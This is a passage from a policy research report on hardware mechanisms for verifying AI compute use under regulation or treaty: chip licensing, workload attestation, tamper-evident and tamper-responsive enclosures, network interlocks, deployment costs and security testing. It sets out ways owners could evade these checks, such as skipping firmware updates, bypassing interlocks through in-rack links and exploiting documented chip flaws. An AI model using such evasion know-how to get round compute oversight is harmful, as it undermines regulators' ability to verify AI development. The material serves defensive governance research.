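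Petrie's firmware design is simpler than the off-switch that Petrie later proposed for new chips. Each license is a small signed file that identifies one chip, has a serial number and allows a set number of clock cycles. The firmware checks the regulator's signature, checks that the serial number is higher than the last one used, and records the new number. The allowance then runs down as the chip is used, and the chip stops when the allowance reaches zero, as in the off-switch.

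Petrie's sample license allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. An H100, which runs at roughly 1.7 billion cycles per second, would use that up in just under a week. O'Gara and colleagues describe licenses that instead count arithmetic operations or memory transfers. Those would fit a limit on training more closely, but they need a more complicated meter, whereas every chip can count its own clock cycles.

The hardest part is keeping track of which licenses the owner has already used. If the record is in ordinary memory, the owner can restore an old copy and use the same license again. Fuses are safer because nobody can reset them, but Petrie estimates that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused ones. If 100 are free and each license burns one, the average license has to cover at least 18 days for the chip to last five years. A regulator who stopped issuing licenses in an emergency might then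 wait more than two weeks for some chips to stop. In Petrie's basic design, the chip also loses the rest of its license whenever it powers off, so every power cut would use up another fuse.

In Petrie's alternative, which the off-switch later used, the regulator signs each license for a random number that the chip generates at startup. The chip then needs no record of old licenses, but the owner has to contact the regulator after every restart.

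Large clusters make licensing more awkward. If each of the 16,000 H100s in Meta's Llama 3 training run needed a weekly license, the regulator would have to issue one about every 38 seconds, which a computer could easily do. But if one license arrived late, that chip would stop and might halt the entire run. Operators would therefore want to store several licenses in advance, but each extra license would make a shutdown take longer.

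Counting each chip's cycles separately can't show whether 16,000 chips trained one large model or thousands of small ones. A license can limit the total time an owner's chips can run, but to limit the size of a single training run, the regulator would also need to know which chips were working together.

Petrie thought a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six months. Both are rough estimates made without access to chip designers' internal documents. Petrie expected the work to be simpler than building Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, which had to distinguish mining from other uses.

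*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) is less optimistic and assumes that manufacturers would have to include licensing features in future hardware, probably because of a law or treaty. Whether the H100 can support secure licensing depends largely on details that Nvidia has not published, such as how many fuses are free and whether firmware can reliably stop all computation. Signing a new license at every restart would get around a lack of fuses, so Petrie's case for a basic version is fairly convincing. But Bill Foster, the congressman behind one of the chip security bills, planned to require both location checks and a block on unlicensed chips, and Reuters described the block as more complex.

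### Workload attestation

Workload attestation produces a signed record of what a chip ran. A regulator could use it to check, for example, that a company trained only the models it had declared. Petrie and Aarne describe a method that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were developing in 2025. Keys in the general-purpose processor and the GPU sign a description of the software that the machine loaded at startup. A temporary key then signs any code and data that the machine loads later. The developer gives the logs to an auditor, who checks that they match the signatures.

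Much of this runs as software on the host computer and uses security features that the chips already have, so the first versions may need no new GPU firmware. But the auditor sees the developer's code and data, which rivals in a treaty would be unlikely to accept. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a program could eventually inspect the logs inside the protected environment and release only a certificate that the work followed the rules.

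The record covers only the machines that produced it. As of April 2025, Nvidia's early version of confidential computing worked on a single server with an AMD or Intel processor. It did not support groups of servers or Nvidia's own Grace processor, which the Blackwell NVL72 uses. With eight GPUs per server, the 16,000 H100s used to train Llama 3 would have produced 2,000 separate records. An auditor would have to confirm that all 2,000 servers worked on the same model and that no unlisted server took part.

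Rack-wide confidential computing, as on the Vera Rubin NVL72, would reduce the number of records, but a run of 16,000 GPUs would still need more than 200 racks. The links between racks would need encryption and authentication, and the auditor would need a complete list of members. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) describes the existing tools as a patchwork that still has to be made into an end-to-end system, with tamper-evident cameras and access records alongside the chips' own reports.

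A developer could train a secret model on machines without the logging software, and the records from its other machines would still be valid. To detect this, a regulator would need to know how many chips the developer has and account for each chip's time. Offline licensing could help, because a regulator could refuse new licenses until the developer supplied records for the previous period.

### What firmware cannot add

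Firmware can use only the sensors an accelerator already has. It might stop signing if temperature or voltage readings are abnormal, but it can't detect that someone opened the housing while the power was off unless the hardware can record this.

Key storage is just as hard to improve. New firmware can restrict which programs use the secret key and can stop signing messages it shouldn't, but the key stays in the same fuses, behind the same layers of metal. If attackers found a cheap way to read those fuses, the manufacturer could not safely send each chip a replacement key over the internet, because it would have to use the old key to tell real chips from impostors. It could bring the chips in and load new keys under supervision, but the new keys would sit in equally weak storage.

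Firmware updates also have no effect on chips that never receive them. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, and their owners have good reason to keep the old version. Manufacturers can install and lock the update on new chips before sale, and Petrie suggests requiring it for warranty service or for easier approval of future purchases. Those incentives matter little to someone who bought a smuggled chip and expects no support.

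Skipping a firmware update undermines licensing much more than location checks. A smuggled chip running old firmware works normally without a license. It also fails to respond to location checks, but a regulator who knows that the chip exists and who bought it can treat the missing response as a lead.

### Spectre and Meltdown

The computer industry has already had to use both updates and new chips to correct the same hardware problem. In June 2017, researchers warned Intel about Spectre and Meltdown, two groups of flaws that let one program read another's data. The flaws came from the way processors guess which instructions they will need next, and affected most Intel processors then in use and some from other companies.

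The public learned of Meltdown and Spectre in early January 2018, about seven months after the first warning. Operating system companies released changes that dealt with Meltdown, and Intel released updates to its microcode (the low-level code inside a processor) to help with part of Spectre. Later that month, Intel asked customers to stop installing some of the updates because they were making computers restart unexpectedly. By mid-March, it had released microcode updates for all affected products from the previous five years.

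Fixes in new chips took longer. In October 2018, Intel began selling desktop processors with a built-in fix for Meltdown, and in April 2019 it launched server processors with fixes for Meltdown and part of Spectre.

| Step | Time since the June 2017 warning |
|---|---|
| First public patches | About 7 months |
| Microcode for five years of affected products | About 9 months |
| Desktop processors with a built-in fix | About 16 months |
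| Server processors with built-in fixes | About 22 months |

These times are close to the estimates for accelerators, which are less than a year for firmware and about two years for a hardware change that reaches the right chip early enough. Intel had some advantages that a company adding a new verification feature would lack. It was repairing circuits it knew well, and it could put the changes into processors already in development.

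The patches slowed some programs noticeably. The new hardware reduced that slowdown but did not end the need for patches. One form of Spectre still required software changes, and researchers kept finding related flaws.

The Spectre and Meltdown patches were also easier to distribute than a verification feature would be, because most computer owners wanted patches that protected their own data. The accelerator owners whom a regulator most wants to check have an incentive not to install a verification feature.

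## External modules and tamper-resistant enclosures for existing chips

Technicians can plug a guarantee processor into the server and fit a secure enclosure around it and the accelerator, which adds the sensors and safer key storage that firmware cannot provide. Petrie and Aarne call this combination flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first report in the same series, allows each enclosure to hold either one accelerator or several that share a guarantee processor.

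The guarantee processor can be much slower than the accelerator because it only has to check samples. Petrie and Aarne suggest making it about as fast as one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell GPU. It could then repeat about half a percent of the GPU's calculations and compare the results.

### Modules that plug into a server

The table compares four places to put a guarantee processor. The data center's operator has to cooperate with all of them.

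| Module | What it can observe | What it can block | Who else must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement network card | Data going to and from other servers | Communication with other servers | Network card designer |
| Management module | Power use, temperature, firmware versions | Possibly the server's startup | Server maker |
| Plug-in card that reads memory | The model and its intermediate results | Nothing directly | Accelerator designer, if confidential computing is on |
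| External power sensor | Electricity use over time | Nothing, unless it includes a switch | Usually nobody |

*The network card.* Modern network cards handle up to 100 gigabytes per second and already contain encryption hardware. Amazon's Nitro cards also keep cloud customers' data separate. But Nvidia makes many of the network cards in AI servers, so using the network card for verification sometimes still requires Nvidia's help. Large cloud companies also have their own systems for managing networks, and Petrie and Aarne think replacing those systems would be costly.

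The plug-in management modules in many servers follow an industry standard called DC-SCM. The one in the NVL72 is slightly smaller than the standard but uses the same electrical connections. Replacing the module would hardly affect the accelerators' performance, so operators might accept this more readily than a new network card. But the accelerators' data doesn't pass through the module, so an owner could more easily feed the module false readings.

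Each NVL72 tray has eight slots for storage drives, some of which may be free, and a verification card could plug into one. Nvidia lets other companies' devices read an accelerator's memory directly, so the card could take snapshots at random times. It would store a short fingerprint, or hash, of each snapshot, and the developer would later have to produce data that matches the hash. However, the card's requests pass through several components that a skilled owner might alter. As of April 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing also blocked such reads, so Nvidia would have to change it before an operator could use it alongside the card.

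A power sensor works with any accelerator, and falsifying its readings normally requires altering the wiring. However, converting energy use into a count of operations is difficult. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets a target of at most 10 percent error on H100s. With that error, a developer who reports 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations may have done anything from 8.6 × 10²⁴ to 10.5 × 10²⁴, a range that spans the EU's threshold. The sensor could expose a developer who reports a tenth of the true figure, but it couldn't show whether a developer close to the threshold had crossed it.

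Operators can also attach a network tap, which copies the traffic on a cable, without modifying the server. On optical fiber, the tap can be a simple splitter that diverts some of the light. According to *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026), the German stock exchange already uses dozens of devices that record and timestamp traffic. A passive tap can't block traffic, but the network keeps running if the tap's electronics fail.

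### How a network card can act as an interlock

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for outside companies to build an interlock, since all data going to other servers already passes through it. Combining their methods for encrypting traffic and counting operations gives the following sequence:

1. The operator switches off the accelerators for long enough to clear their memory. After the restart, each guarantee processor creates a new session number and sets its count of operations to zero.
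2. The operator declares which devices will exchange data.
3. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of its declared partners. It can use a stored table, or ask an outside authority that may refuse or set a limit.
4. Each processor generates a random key for its outgoing data and sends an encrypted copy to every partner.
5. When an accelerator sends data to another server, the network card encrypts the data, and the guarantee processor can read a sample as it passes.
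6. The receiving card checks who sent the message and decrypts it. It rejects data from anyone else.
7. The message also contains a log of the operations that could have contributed to it. The receiving processor adds any new accelerators to its own log and keeps the higher count for each one.

The log lists accelerators separately to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add that to its own 2,000, giving 5,000. With separate entries, A's log has 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a total of 3,000. A log for a million accelerators would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes they normally exchange.

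A developer could try to reset the count by saving a half-trained model and loading it into a new run as ordinary data. To prevent this, the interlock can block large imports unless an auditor has inspected them or recorded their hash some months earlier. If each run is limited to 10²⁶ operations and imports must wait three months, a developer would need ten consecutive runs to reach 10²⁷ and would spend more than two years in total waiting between them.

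The network card cannot count operations by itself, since the accelerator does the arithmetic. It would have to rely on the code sent to the accelerator, power readings, or the accelerator's performance counters, which users can reset. The interlock is therefore better at controlling which servers work together than at measuring how much work each one does.

### Data paths that avoid the card

The interlock also misses any data that never leaves the rack. The GPUs in an NVL72 exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's own copper links, and the network cards handle only traffic to other racks.

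A single rack can do a lot of training. At its peak of 5 × 10¹⁶ low-precision operations per second, a Rubin GPU is fast enough that 72 of them, running at 30 percent of that speed, would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about three and a half months:

10²⁵ ÷ (72 × 5 × 10¹⁶ × 0.3) ≈ 9.3 million seconds, or 107 days

Most training uses higher precision for at least some of the work, so a real run would take longer. But the interlock would observe only the training data going in and the finished model coming out. The gap is even larger in Google's systems, where more than 9,000 accelerators can share direct links. Cankaya points out that an entire frontier training run could fit inside one such group.

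Reading the copper links is hard. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) says that tapping the connections of individual chips would be "very difficult". Cankaya describes two ways to do it. Nvidia could modify its switch chips to copy a sample of the traffic, or a supplier could modify the small chips that boost signals along a cable, which would add at least 60 nanoseconds of delay at each of those chips. Either option would need at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could start. According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin NVL72 also encrypts all its NVLink traffic, so the guarantee processor would need the keys to read what a tap recorded.

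Besides the network that links racks for training, an NVL72 has two connections that are easier to forget: one to the internet and stored data, and another for the management controllers. An owner could send results through either of these if the interlock covered only the training network.

One solution is to treat a rack, or a group of racks, as a sealed unit and monitor everything that enters or leaves. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) does this for a cluster, with a gateway that records a hash of all its outside traffic. The owner keeps the original data and must produce random samples of it on request. Inspectors can then have the declared computation repeated in a secure environment to check that the output matches.

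Monitoring only the cables that leave a cluster takes little hardware if the cluster is serving customers. Cankaya estimates that text going to and from 256 GPUs amounts to less than 1 gigabit per second. For a data center with 200,000 GPUs, the parts would cost about $885,000 even if traffic were 100 times higher than expected. That is roughly 0.01 percent of the data center's cost, compared with 0.2 to 1.5 percent for taps on the optical links between accelerators. But the savings depend on no data leaving the cluster any other way, so the cluster needs an enclosure.

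### Enclosures from one board to a whole building

An enclosure can surround one accelerator board, a server, a rack or something larger. Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be faster to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip. An enclosure for a standard rack might work for several generations of accelerators.

Large enclosures need opening more often. Hardware faults caused at most about 360 of the interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training run, or 0.15 per accelerator per year. The table assumes that a technician has to open the enclosure for one in four of these interruptions and that a restart fixes the rest.

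| Enclosure around | Accelerators inside | Repairs per year | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerator board | 1 | 0.04 | Fitting it around each board and its cooler |
| One server | 8 | 0.3 | Making a version for each server model |
| One rack | 72 | 3 | Opening it exposes 72 accelerators |
| Eight racks | 576 | 22 | It needs doors that people use regularly |

Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that nobody has to open the enclosure after every failure. At the failure rate in the table, a rack sealed for five years would lose about 13 of its 72 accelerators, so the owner would have to buy nearly a fifth more computing power than needed. Spares work better in an NVL72, where every GPU connects to central switches, than in Google's grids, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between its neighbors.

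*Cooling.* A larger enclosure can hold both the chip and its cooler, so it doesn't need a thin, heat-conducting layer between them. Only air or liquid then has to cross the wall. For air, Petrie and Aarne propose a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path for a probe. Liquid can pass through the wall in pipes, or a closed loop inside can transfer its heat to a second loop outside. The GPUs in a Blackwell NVL72 give off up to 86 kilowatts, which takes about two liters of water per second to remove if the water warms by 10 °C. Heat exchangers of this capacity are standard industrial equipment, but they need space in or beside the rack.

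*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a simple enclosure for eight Blackwell racks. Sheet metal blocks radio signals, doors allow maintenance, and cables, water and air enter through channels with at least two right-angle bends. The design also uses sensors, jammers and guards, and its parts should cost less than 1 percent of what the cluster costs. The enclosure doesn't have to stop every leak, because copying out a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, would take more than three years at 5 kilobits per second.

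An entire building can also serve as the enclosure. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities with strict internal partitions and one-way data links, and concludes that they can be built today with proven technology. But these would be new buildings, designed mainly to stop outsiders from stealing models. For verification, inspectors would also need protection against the building's owner.

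### What happens when someone opens it

A *tamper-evident* enclosure leaves traces for an inspector to find. It can use numbered seals, cameras or a surface with a pattern that nobody can reproduce. Petrie and Aarne note that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but doing so unnoticed on a large share of a data center's accelerators would be much harder. Tamper-evident enclosures are the quickest kind to introduce because most data centers already have cameras.

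A *tamper-responsive* enclosure reacts to tampering automatically, so it needs sensors that run continuously, usually with a battery. The mildest response is to erase the signing keys, after which the chip can still compute but can no longer sign claims about itself. If each accelerator regularly sends a signed message confirming that nothing is wrong, inspectors can investigate when the messages stop.

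The strongest response to tampering is to destroy the accelerator. Scattering antifuses through the chip would require a new design, but a retrofit can use large capacitors that charge during normal operation and send a damaging voltage into the chip if the sensors detect an intrusion. At the 2025 BSides Las Vegas security conference, researchers described testing GPU self-destruction with commercially available products. In the design described in the flexHEG reports, this circuit is separate from the guarantee processor so that a hacker or a foreign government can't trigger it remotely.

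If the signing key comes from a PUF in the enclosure wall, opening the enclosure destroys the key. The enclosure could also prevent further use of the accelerator by encrypting firmware that the accelerator needs to run. But one leaked copy of that firmware would let an attacker restart every accelerator that used it.

Rival governments also have to trust the enclosure's designer, because proving that an enclosure has no hidden weakness is harder than checking a processor's logic. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests putting one bloc's enclosure inside another's, so that a cheat would have to defeat both. That might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 percent to 10 percent of the accelerator's cost. Alternatively, each side could build the enclosures for the other side's chips, since it would have a strong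 incentive to make them hard to open.

### Repairs, false alarms and inspections

Repairs create opportunities for tampering. In a fleet of 100,000 eight-GPU servers, the failure rate above would require technicians to open about 84 enclosures a day. If an inspector spent two hours on each repair, the fleet would need about 40 full-time inspectors. Operators could reduce the risk by swapping the whole sealed server for a spare and repairing the broken one in a supervised workshop.

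False alarms are much more expensive with a tamper-responsive enclosure than with a tamper-evident one. Suppose one server enclosure in 1,000 gives a false alarm each year, which comes to 100 alarms across the fleet. With tamper-evident enclosures, that means about two extra inspections a week. If each alarm destroyed a server's eight accelerators, the owner could lose up to $31 million of equipment a year, assuming about $310,000 per server. This is a strong reason to start with tamper evidence or key erasure.

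False alarms can also hide real attacks. If 100 a year is normal, random variation will often produce 90 or 110, so ten deliberate break-ins would not stand out in the yearly total. Inspectors would have to find the cause of each alarm. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that both sides should test the system first to learn which faults are common, and agree in advance on how to investigate unexplained ones.

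Inspectors can check undisturbed enclosures by random sampling. If the owner has tampered with a share *p* of them, and inspectors open *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the owner has altered 1 percent of the fleet, or 1,000 servers, inspectors who check 300 servers have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered server. For a given percentage, the number of inspections needed hardly depends on the fleet's size. The formula behind these figures, which MIRI uses, assumes that inspectors always recognize an altered enclosure. If they recognize only half of them, they need about 600 inspections for the same chance. If only 0.1 percent of servers are altered, they need about 3,000 inspections even if they recognize every altered enclosure.

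### The flexHEG roadmap

Petrie and Aarne divide the development of a retrofit into four projects and estimate that a major outside effort would cost $10 million to $100 million.

| Project | Result | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | A tested design based on existing methods | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor | A study of existing network cards; an open design for a new processor | 2–4 for the study, 10–40 for the design |
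| Record of computations | A language for describing AI workloads, ways to check the description, and translation tools | About 24 |
| Automated checks | Software that decides whether a workload follows the rules | 4 for basic rules, 10 or more for complex ones |

The total is 42 person-years at the low end, without the work on complex rules, and about 92 at the high end, with it. A team of 30 would need 1.4 to 3.1 years if everyone could work in parallel throughout, which is optimistic because each project depends partly on the ones before it. At $300,000 per person-year, the work would cost $13 million to $28 million, and the rest of the budget could pay for making and attacking test chips.

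The third project seems the most uncertain. It would record every operation on every block of data and how data moves between accelerators, in a format called a compute graph. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each accelerator would produce about 10 kilobytes of these records per second. One accelerator's records are easy to store, but 100,000 accelerators would produce a gigabyte per second, too much for each device to keep a full copy. The guarantee processors would have to work together to summarize the records without losing evidence of a violation. If this fails, Petrie and Aarne suggest using the same hardware with a simpler classifier that looks for suspicious patterns in power use and traffic.

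They think deployment could take two to four years if integration with current hardware is straightforward. Counting from April 2025, that means between spring 2027 and spring 2029, so their 2027 goal was possible only near the fast end of the estimate. They chose that year because companies planned to build huge data centers between 2025 and 2030 that might remain in use for years. If integration turns out to be hard, accelerator designers would have to build the features into their chips, which would take as long as developing a new chip.

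Other estimates are shorter because they end at an earlier stage. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that companies or governments could probably design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years and then retrofit it. This estimate assumes strong political support and excludes manufacture and installation. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites an estimate that compelling prototypes would take 18 months of concerted work. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the tamper-evident enclosure alone might be ready for use in one to three years if it avoids unproven technology.

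Cankaya sets a deployment time of weeks or months as a design requirement, not a forecast, and tries to meet it by using only parts that suppliers already sell. The design relies on guards and cameras because Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon build an enclosure that is safe from a capable government without them. Relying on them seems sensible for a treaty that allows inspectors on site, but the design would not help with a data center that inspectors can't enter.

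### Prototypes and products in 2025 and 2026

Developers have built or tested several parts of a retrofit. By April 2025, a flexHEG prototype was measuring an accelerator's power use at high resolution. IBM and Private Machines were selling four devices with the highest rating for physical protection under a US government standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though researchers had extracted a key from an older IBM model. These devices protect small security processors, so their makers have not had to remove as much heat as an AI server produces.

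Radio sensing could protect a larger space. Staat and colleagues' *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2022) describes a transmitter and a receiver inside a computer's housing that measure how a radio signal reflects off everything around them. A large change sets off an alarm. Petrie and Aarne note that the tests used only metal probes. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) warns that a determined attacker might build a copy of the system to practice on. It also explains that the signal must reach every part of the enclosure, which can be difficult in an existing computer.

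The startup TamperSec is developing enclosures specifically for AI hardware. In a job advertisement on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h wrote that its product prevents modifications as small as a nanometer to AI chips. This is the company's own claim, and skilled attackers would need to test it publicly before a government could rely on it.

Two projects in 2026 involved more than a single component. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s that combines network taps with repeated calculations. Amodo was still building the pilot in mid-2026.

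Lucid Computing, a startup, is adding verification hardware to two servers in a working research cluster, each with eight H100s. A new management module starts before the rest of the server, checks the firmware of the other parts and signs the power readings. A programmable network card and a second device limit the server's traffic. The module and card are prototypes built from reprogrammable chips, which avoids the wait for new chips to be manufactured. An independent team will attack the system to test its security. The project runs for 18 months, so final results may not appear until about the start of 2028.

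Lucid describes scaling from two servers to 100,000 accelerators as an unsolved problem. It expects the hardest parts to be handling so many devices and proving that technicians have installed each one correctly. Since the most advanced public pilots covered one rack or less in 2026, large-scale deployment in 2027 looks very unlikely. Deployment in 2028 or 2029 is possible for a simpler system of taps, power sensors and seals, especially if the pilots go well.

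### Installing modules in 100,000 servers

Even a finished design takes time to install. The following example assumes 100,000 servers, each with eight GPUs and eight fast network cards. It also assumes 500 technicians, who each spend 35 hours a week on installation and cost $100 per hour. Lost revenue is based on Cankaya's estimate that a group of 32 servers earns $100,000 a day, or about $130 per server per hour. That is probably too high for most fleets, since it assumes that customers buy everything the servers can produce.

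| Retrofit | Work per server | Time out of service | Time for the fleet | Labor | Lost revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management module | 0.5 hours | 1 hour | 3 weeks | $5 million | $13 million |
| Eight network cards, one server at a time | 4 hours | 4 hours | 23 weeks | $40 million | $52 million |
| Eight network cards, 32 servers at a time | 4 hours | 24 hours | 23 weeks | $40 million | $313 million |
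| Server enclosure | 12 hours | 24 hours | 69 weeks | $120 million | $313 million |

The estimate of work per server is a guess and includes testing. The two rows for network cards differ because accelerators often work in groups. In a group of 32 servers, if the operator can move jobs off one server to replace its card, the other 31 keep earning revenue. If old and new cards can't exchange encrypted data, all 32 have to change at once, and the whole group may stop for a day.

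More technicians would shorten the schedule only if the parts arrived fast enough. The fleet needs 800,000 network cards, and a supplier delivering 50,000 a month would take 16 months. At an assumed $2,000 each, the cards would cost $1.6 billion, far more than the labor and downtime. Cankaya values 32 comparable servers at about $10 million, so the fleet would be worth about $31 billion and the cards would add roughly 5 percent to its cost. Petrie and Aarne guess that companies might accept an added cost of 1 or 2 percent in typical conditions and 5 percent if regulations required it.

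A cheaper plan would be to install management modules and power sensors everywhere first, and add interlocks only to clusters large enough for frontier training. If those clusters held a tenth of the servers, the same supplier could deliver their cards in less than two months. Inspectors would then have to make sure the owner didn't secretly connect the remaining servers into another large cluster.

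## Testing and security review of a new feature

If the network cards in that example share a design flaw, technicians will install 800,000 flawed cards. Testing should catch such a flaw first, but a verification feature that works perfectly can still be easy to cheat, and a rival government might not accept it even if it resists every known attack. The table therefore separates four questions, and its times are rough estimates.

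| Question | Work before manufacture | Work on finished chips | Time once chips exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the feature work? | Simulation, emulation, formal proof | Running workloads with known results | 2–5 months |
| Does it fail under heat and age? | Calculations for known materials | Stress tests in ovens and climate chambers | 6 weeks to 3 months |
| Can an opponent defeat it? | Outside experts read the design and code | Laboratories attack samples | 3–12 months |
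| Can a rival state trust that it hides no backdoor? | Its engineers inspect the design | They compare random chips with that design | 6 months or more |

All the work on finished chips can run in parallel, since each laboratory needs only its own samples. Repairs are harder to overlap, because if a laboratory finds a weakness in the wiring, corrected chips take at least two months to arrive, and engineers then have to repeat every test that the change affects. If reviewers find the same weakness earlier, in the RTL, fixing it might delay the project by a few days.

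### Checking that the feature works

Simulation of a large chip might run at 1,000 clock cycles per second. At that speed, simulating one second of an H100's work takes about 20 days. Emulation hardware running at a million cycles per second needs about half an hour.

Post-silicon validation tests manufactured chips at full speed. To check a meter, engineers would run a workload with a known number of operations. For example, multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices takes about 1.1 trillion operations (2 × 8,192³), and the meter should report that number. They would repeat the test at different temperatures, voltages and clock speeds while parts of the chip switch on and off.

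The cause of a wrong count can be hard to find because engineers can follow any signal in a simulation but very few in a real chip. Designers therefore add debugging ports, which the manufacturer must close before sale so that the owner can't use them.

Some properties are too broad to test exhaustively. Trying every value of a 96-bit counter, at a billion per second, would take 2.5 trillion years. *Formal verification* covers all the values with a two-step proof. The software proves that the count is correct at startup, then that no single clock tick can lower it, whatever the inputs. Together, these steps show that the count can never go down. But the proof assumes that every logic gate works as designed, and an attacker who disturbs the supply voltage can break that assumption.

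### Why functional tests say little about security

OpenTitan, an open-source root-of-trust chip from Google, the nonprofit lowRISC and other partners, shows how thorough functional testing can be. According to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), more than 40,000 tests run every night, and they cover over 90 percent of the design. But coverage doesn't measure what an attacker could do with the parts that passed, because functional tests check what the chip is supposed to do, and attackers look for behavior the engineers didn't anticipate.

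A flaw in Caliptra, a root-of-trust block that chip companies can build into their own data center chips, illustrates the difference between testing and security review. In some versions of its firmware, one encryption function could leave the first batch of data out of the check that reveals tampering, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-6458*. A test that encrypted a message, decrypted it and compared the result with the original could easily pass, even though someone could have altered that first batch without the check detecting it.

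### A flaw in code that nobody can replace

Caliptra also had a flaw that was harder to correct because it was in the ROM, the start-up code that is permanently set in the silicon at the factory. The ROM checks a firmware update and then loads it. In one configuration, another processor on the same chip could change the firmware between those two steps. NIST's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026) adds that attestation would still report the version that passed the check. An inspector would receive a correctly signed report about firmware that the chip was not running.

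The flaw was known by June 9, 2026, when the Caliptra project reserved a number for it in the public register of vulnerabilities. The details came out in early August, according to Lutra Security's *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass via Attacker-Chosen AXI Staging Address (TOCTOU)* (2026). The project rated the flaw as medium severity because an attacker must first take control of the other processor. That rating makes sense for a cloud customer worried about hackers, but it is probably too low for a verification feature, because an owner with physical access to the machine has many more chances to gain that control.

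The repair depends on how far along the chip is. Before tapeout, designers can switch to version 2.1.2, which does not have the flaw, and repeat some tests. After tapeout, they need a respin to change the ROM. Once customers have the chips, the manufacturer can only replace them or strengthen the other processor's firmware to make the flaw harder to reach. It is unclear whether any chip on sale contains the faulty code.

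### A physical attack on protected computing

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail on the protected environments in Intel and AMD server processors. The attack worked because the processors were designed, to save time and memory, to encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way each time. This leaked patterns to anyone who could physically monitor the memory. The researchers used these patterns to recover attestation keys with equipment that cost less than $1,000, and could then produce false evidence that an Nvidia GPU was running in confidential mode.

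The researchers had told Intel in April 2025, but there was no simple fix because a firmware update cannot change the encryption circuits. New processors could encrypt data differently each time, though this would make them somewhat slower and use more memory. For processors already in use, the main protection is to keep attackers away from the machine, which isn't possible when the attacker owns it.

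Intel and AMD had never promised to stop attacks of this kind, so their products still met their specifications. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) had already listed the assumptions that users of such processors make, including that nobody with physical access can cheaply extract the chip's secrets.

### Attacking samples in a laboratory

A chipmaker can pay specialists to look for security weaknesses before attackers do. *Public Report* (2023), by the security firm NCC Group, describes a review of Caliptra's ROM and firmware in August and September 2023. Two months is therefore a reasonable allowance for one review of a small block. But a later version of the ROM introduced a flaw, so each major revision needs its own review.

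Physical attacks require finished chips and special equipment. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes tests on engineering samples and production chips. The laboratory, part of a German research institute, looked for keys leaking through power use or radiation, and disturbed the chips with lasers and electromagnetic pulses. It assumed very capable attackers with physical access to the device. The chip's designers supplied special firmware for the tests, which an attacker would not have.

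An accelerator would be harder to test than OpenTitan because it is far larger, hotter and more expensive. The laboratory could focus on the meter and the security processor, but it would also have to check every block that can send them commands.

O'Gara and colleagues want protection that might have to withstand attacks by states. No commercial laboratory can reproduce what hundreds of government specialists might do over several years. If a laboratory fails to break a chip in six months, a buyer learns that an attack would probably take that laboratory more than six months.

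### Heat, age and small samples

Reliability tests are slow, but they also use surprisingly few chips. A common plan takes 77 chips from each of three production batches, 231 in total, and allows no failures. This is good at catching serious faults. Suppose, however, that aging would eventually stop 0.5 percent of chips from reading their signing keys. The chance that all 231 samples pass is

0.995²³¹ ≈ 0.31

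A fault that would eventually stop 5,000 in a million accelerators from responding to location checks has a 31 percent chance of getting through the stress test, even if the test reproduces aging perfectly. Testing 2,310 chips would almost certainly reveal it, but few companies would give up that many accelerators during a shortage.

### Convincing a rival state

An attack laboratory looks for accidental weaknesses. A rival state also has to worry about deliberate ones, which could be introduced in the design or at the factory. The manufacturer might have kept copies of the keys.

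Publishing the design helps with the first of these worries, and is easiest if the feature has its own block. Petrie and Aarne warn that spreading the feature throughout the chip would make outside audits harder. The embedded off-switch has this problem because its blocks are mixed with circuits that Nvidia would not want to disclose.

To check manufacturing, inspectors could pick chips at random and photograph them layer by layer under a microscope, which destroys them. Bellemare also discusses infrared imaging, which leaves the chip intact. Infrared cannot resolve single transistors on a modern chip, so it might reveal an added block of circuitry but not a few altered gates. This is a good reason to make a separate guarantee processor with an older manufacturing process, whose larger circuits are easier to inspect.

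A physical unclonable function (PUF) could help with the keys, since the factory never has to load a key onto the chip. There is no public record of rival states inspecting each other's AI chips in this way, so any estimate of the time needed is mostly a guess.

### How long OpenTitan and Caliptra took

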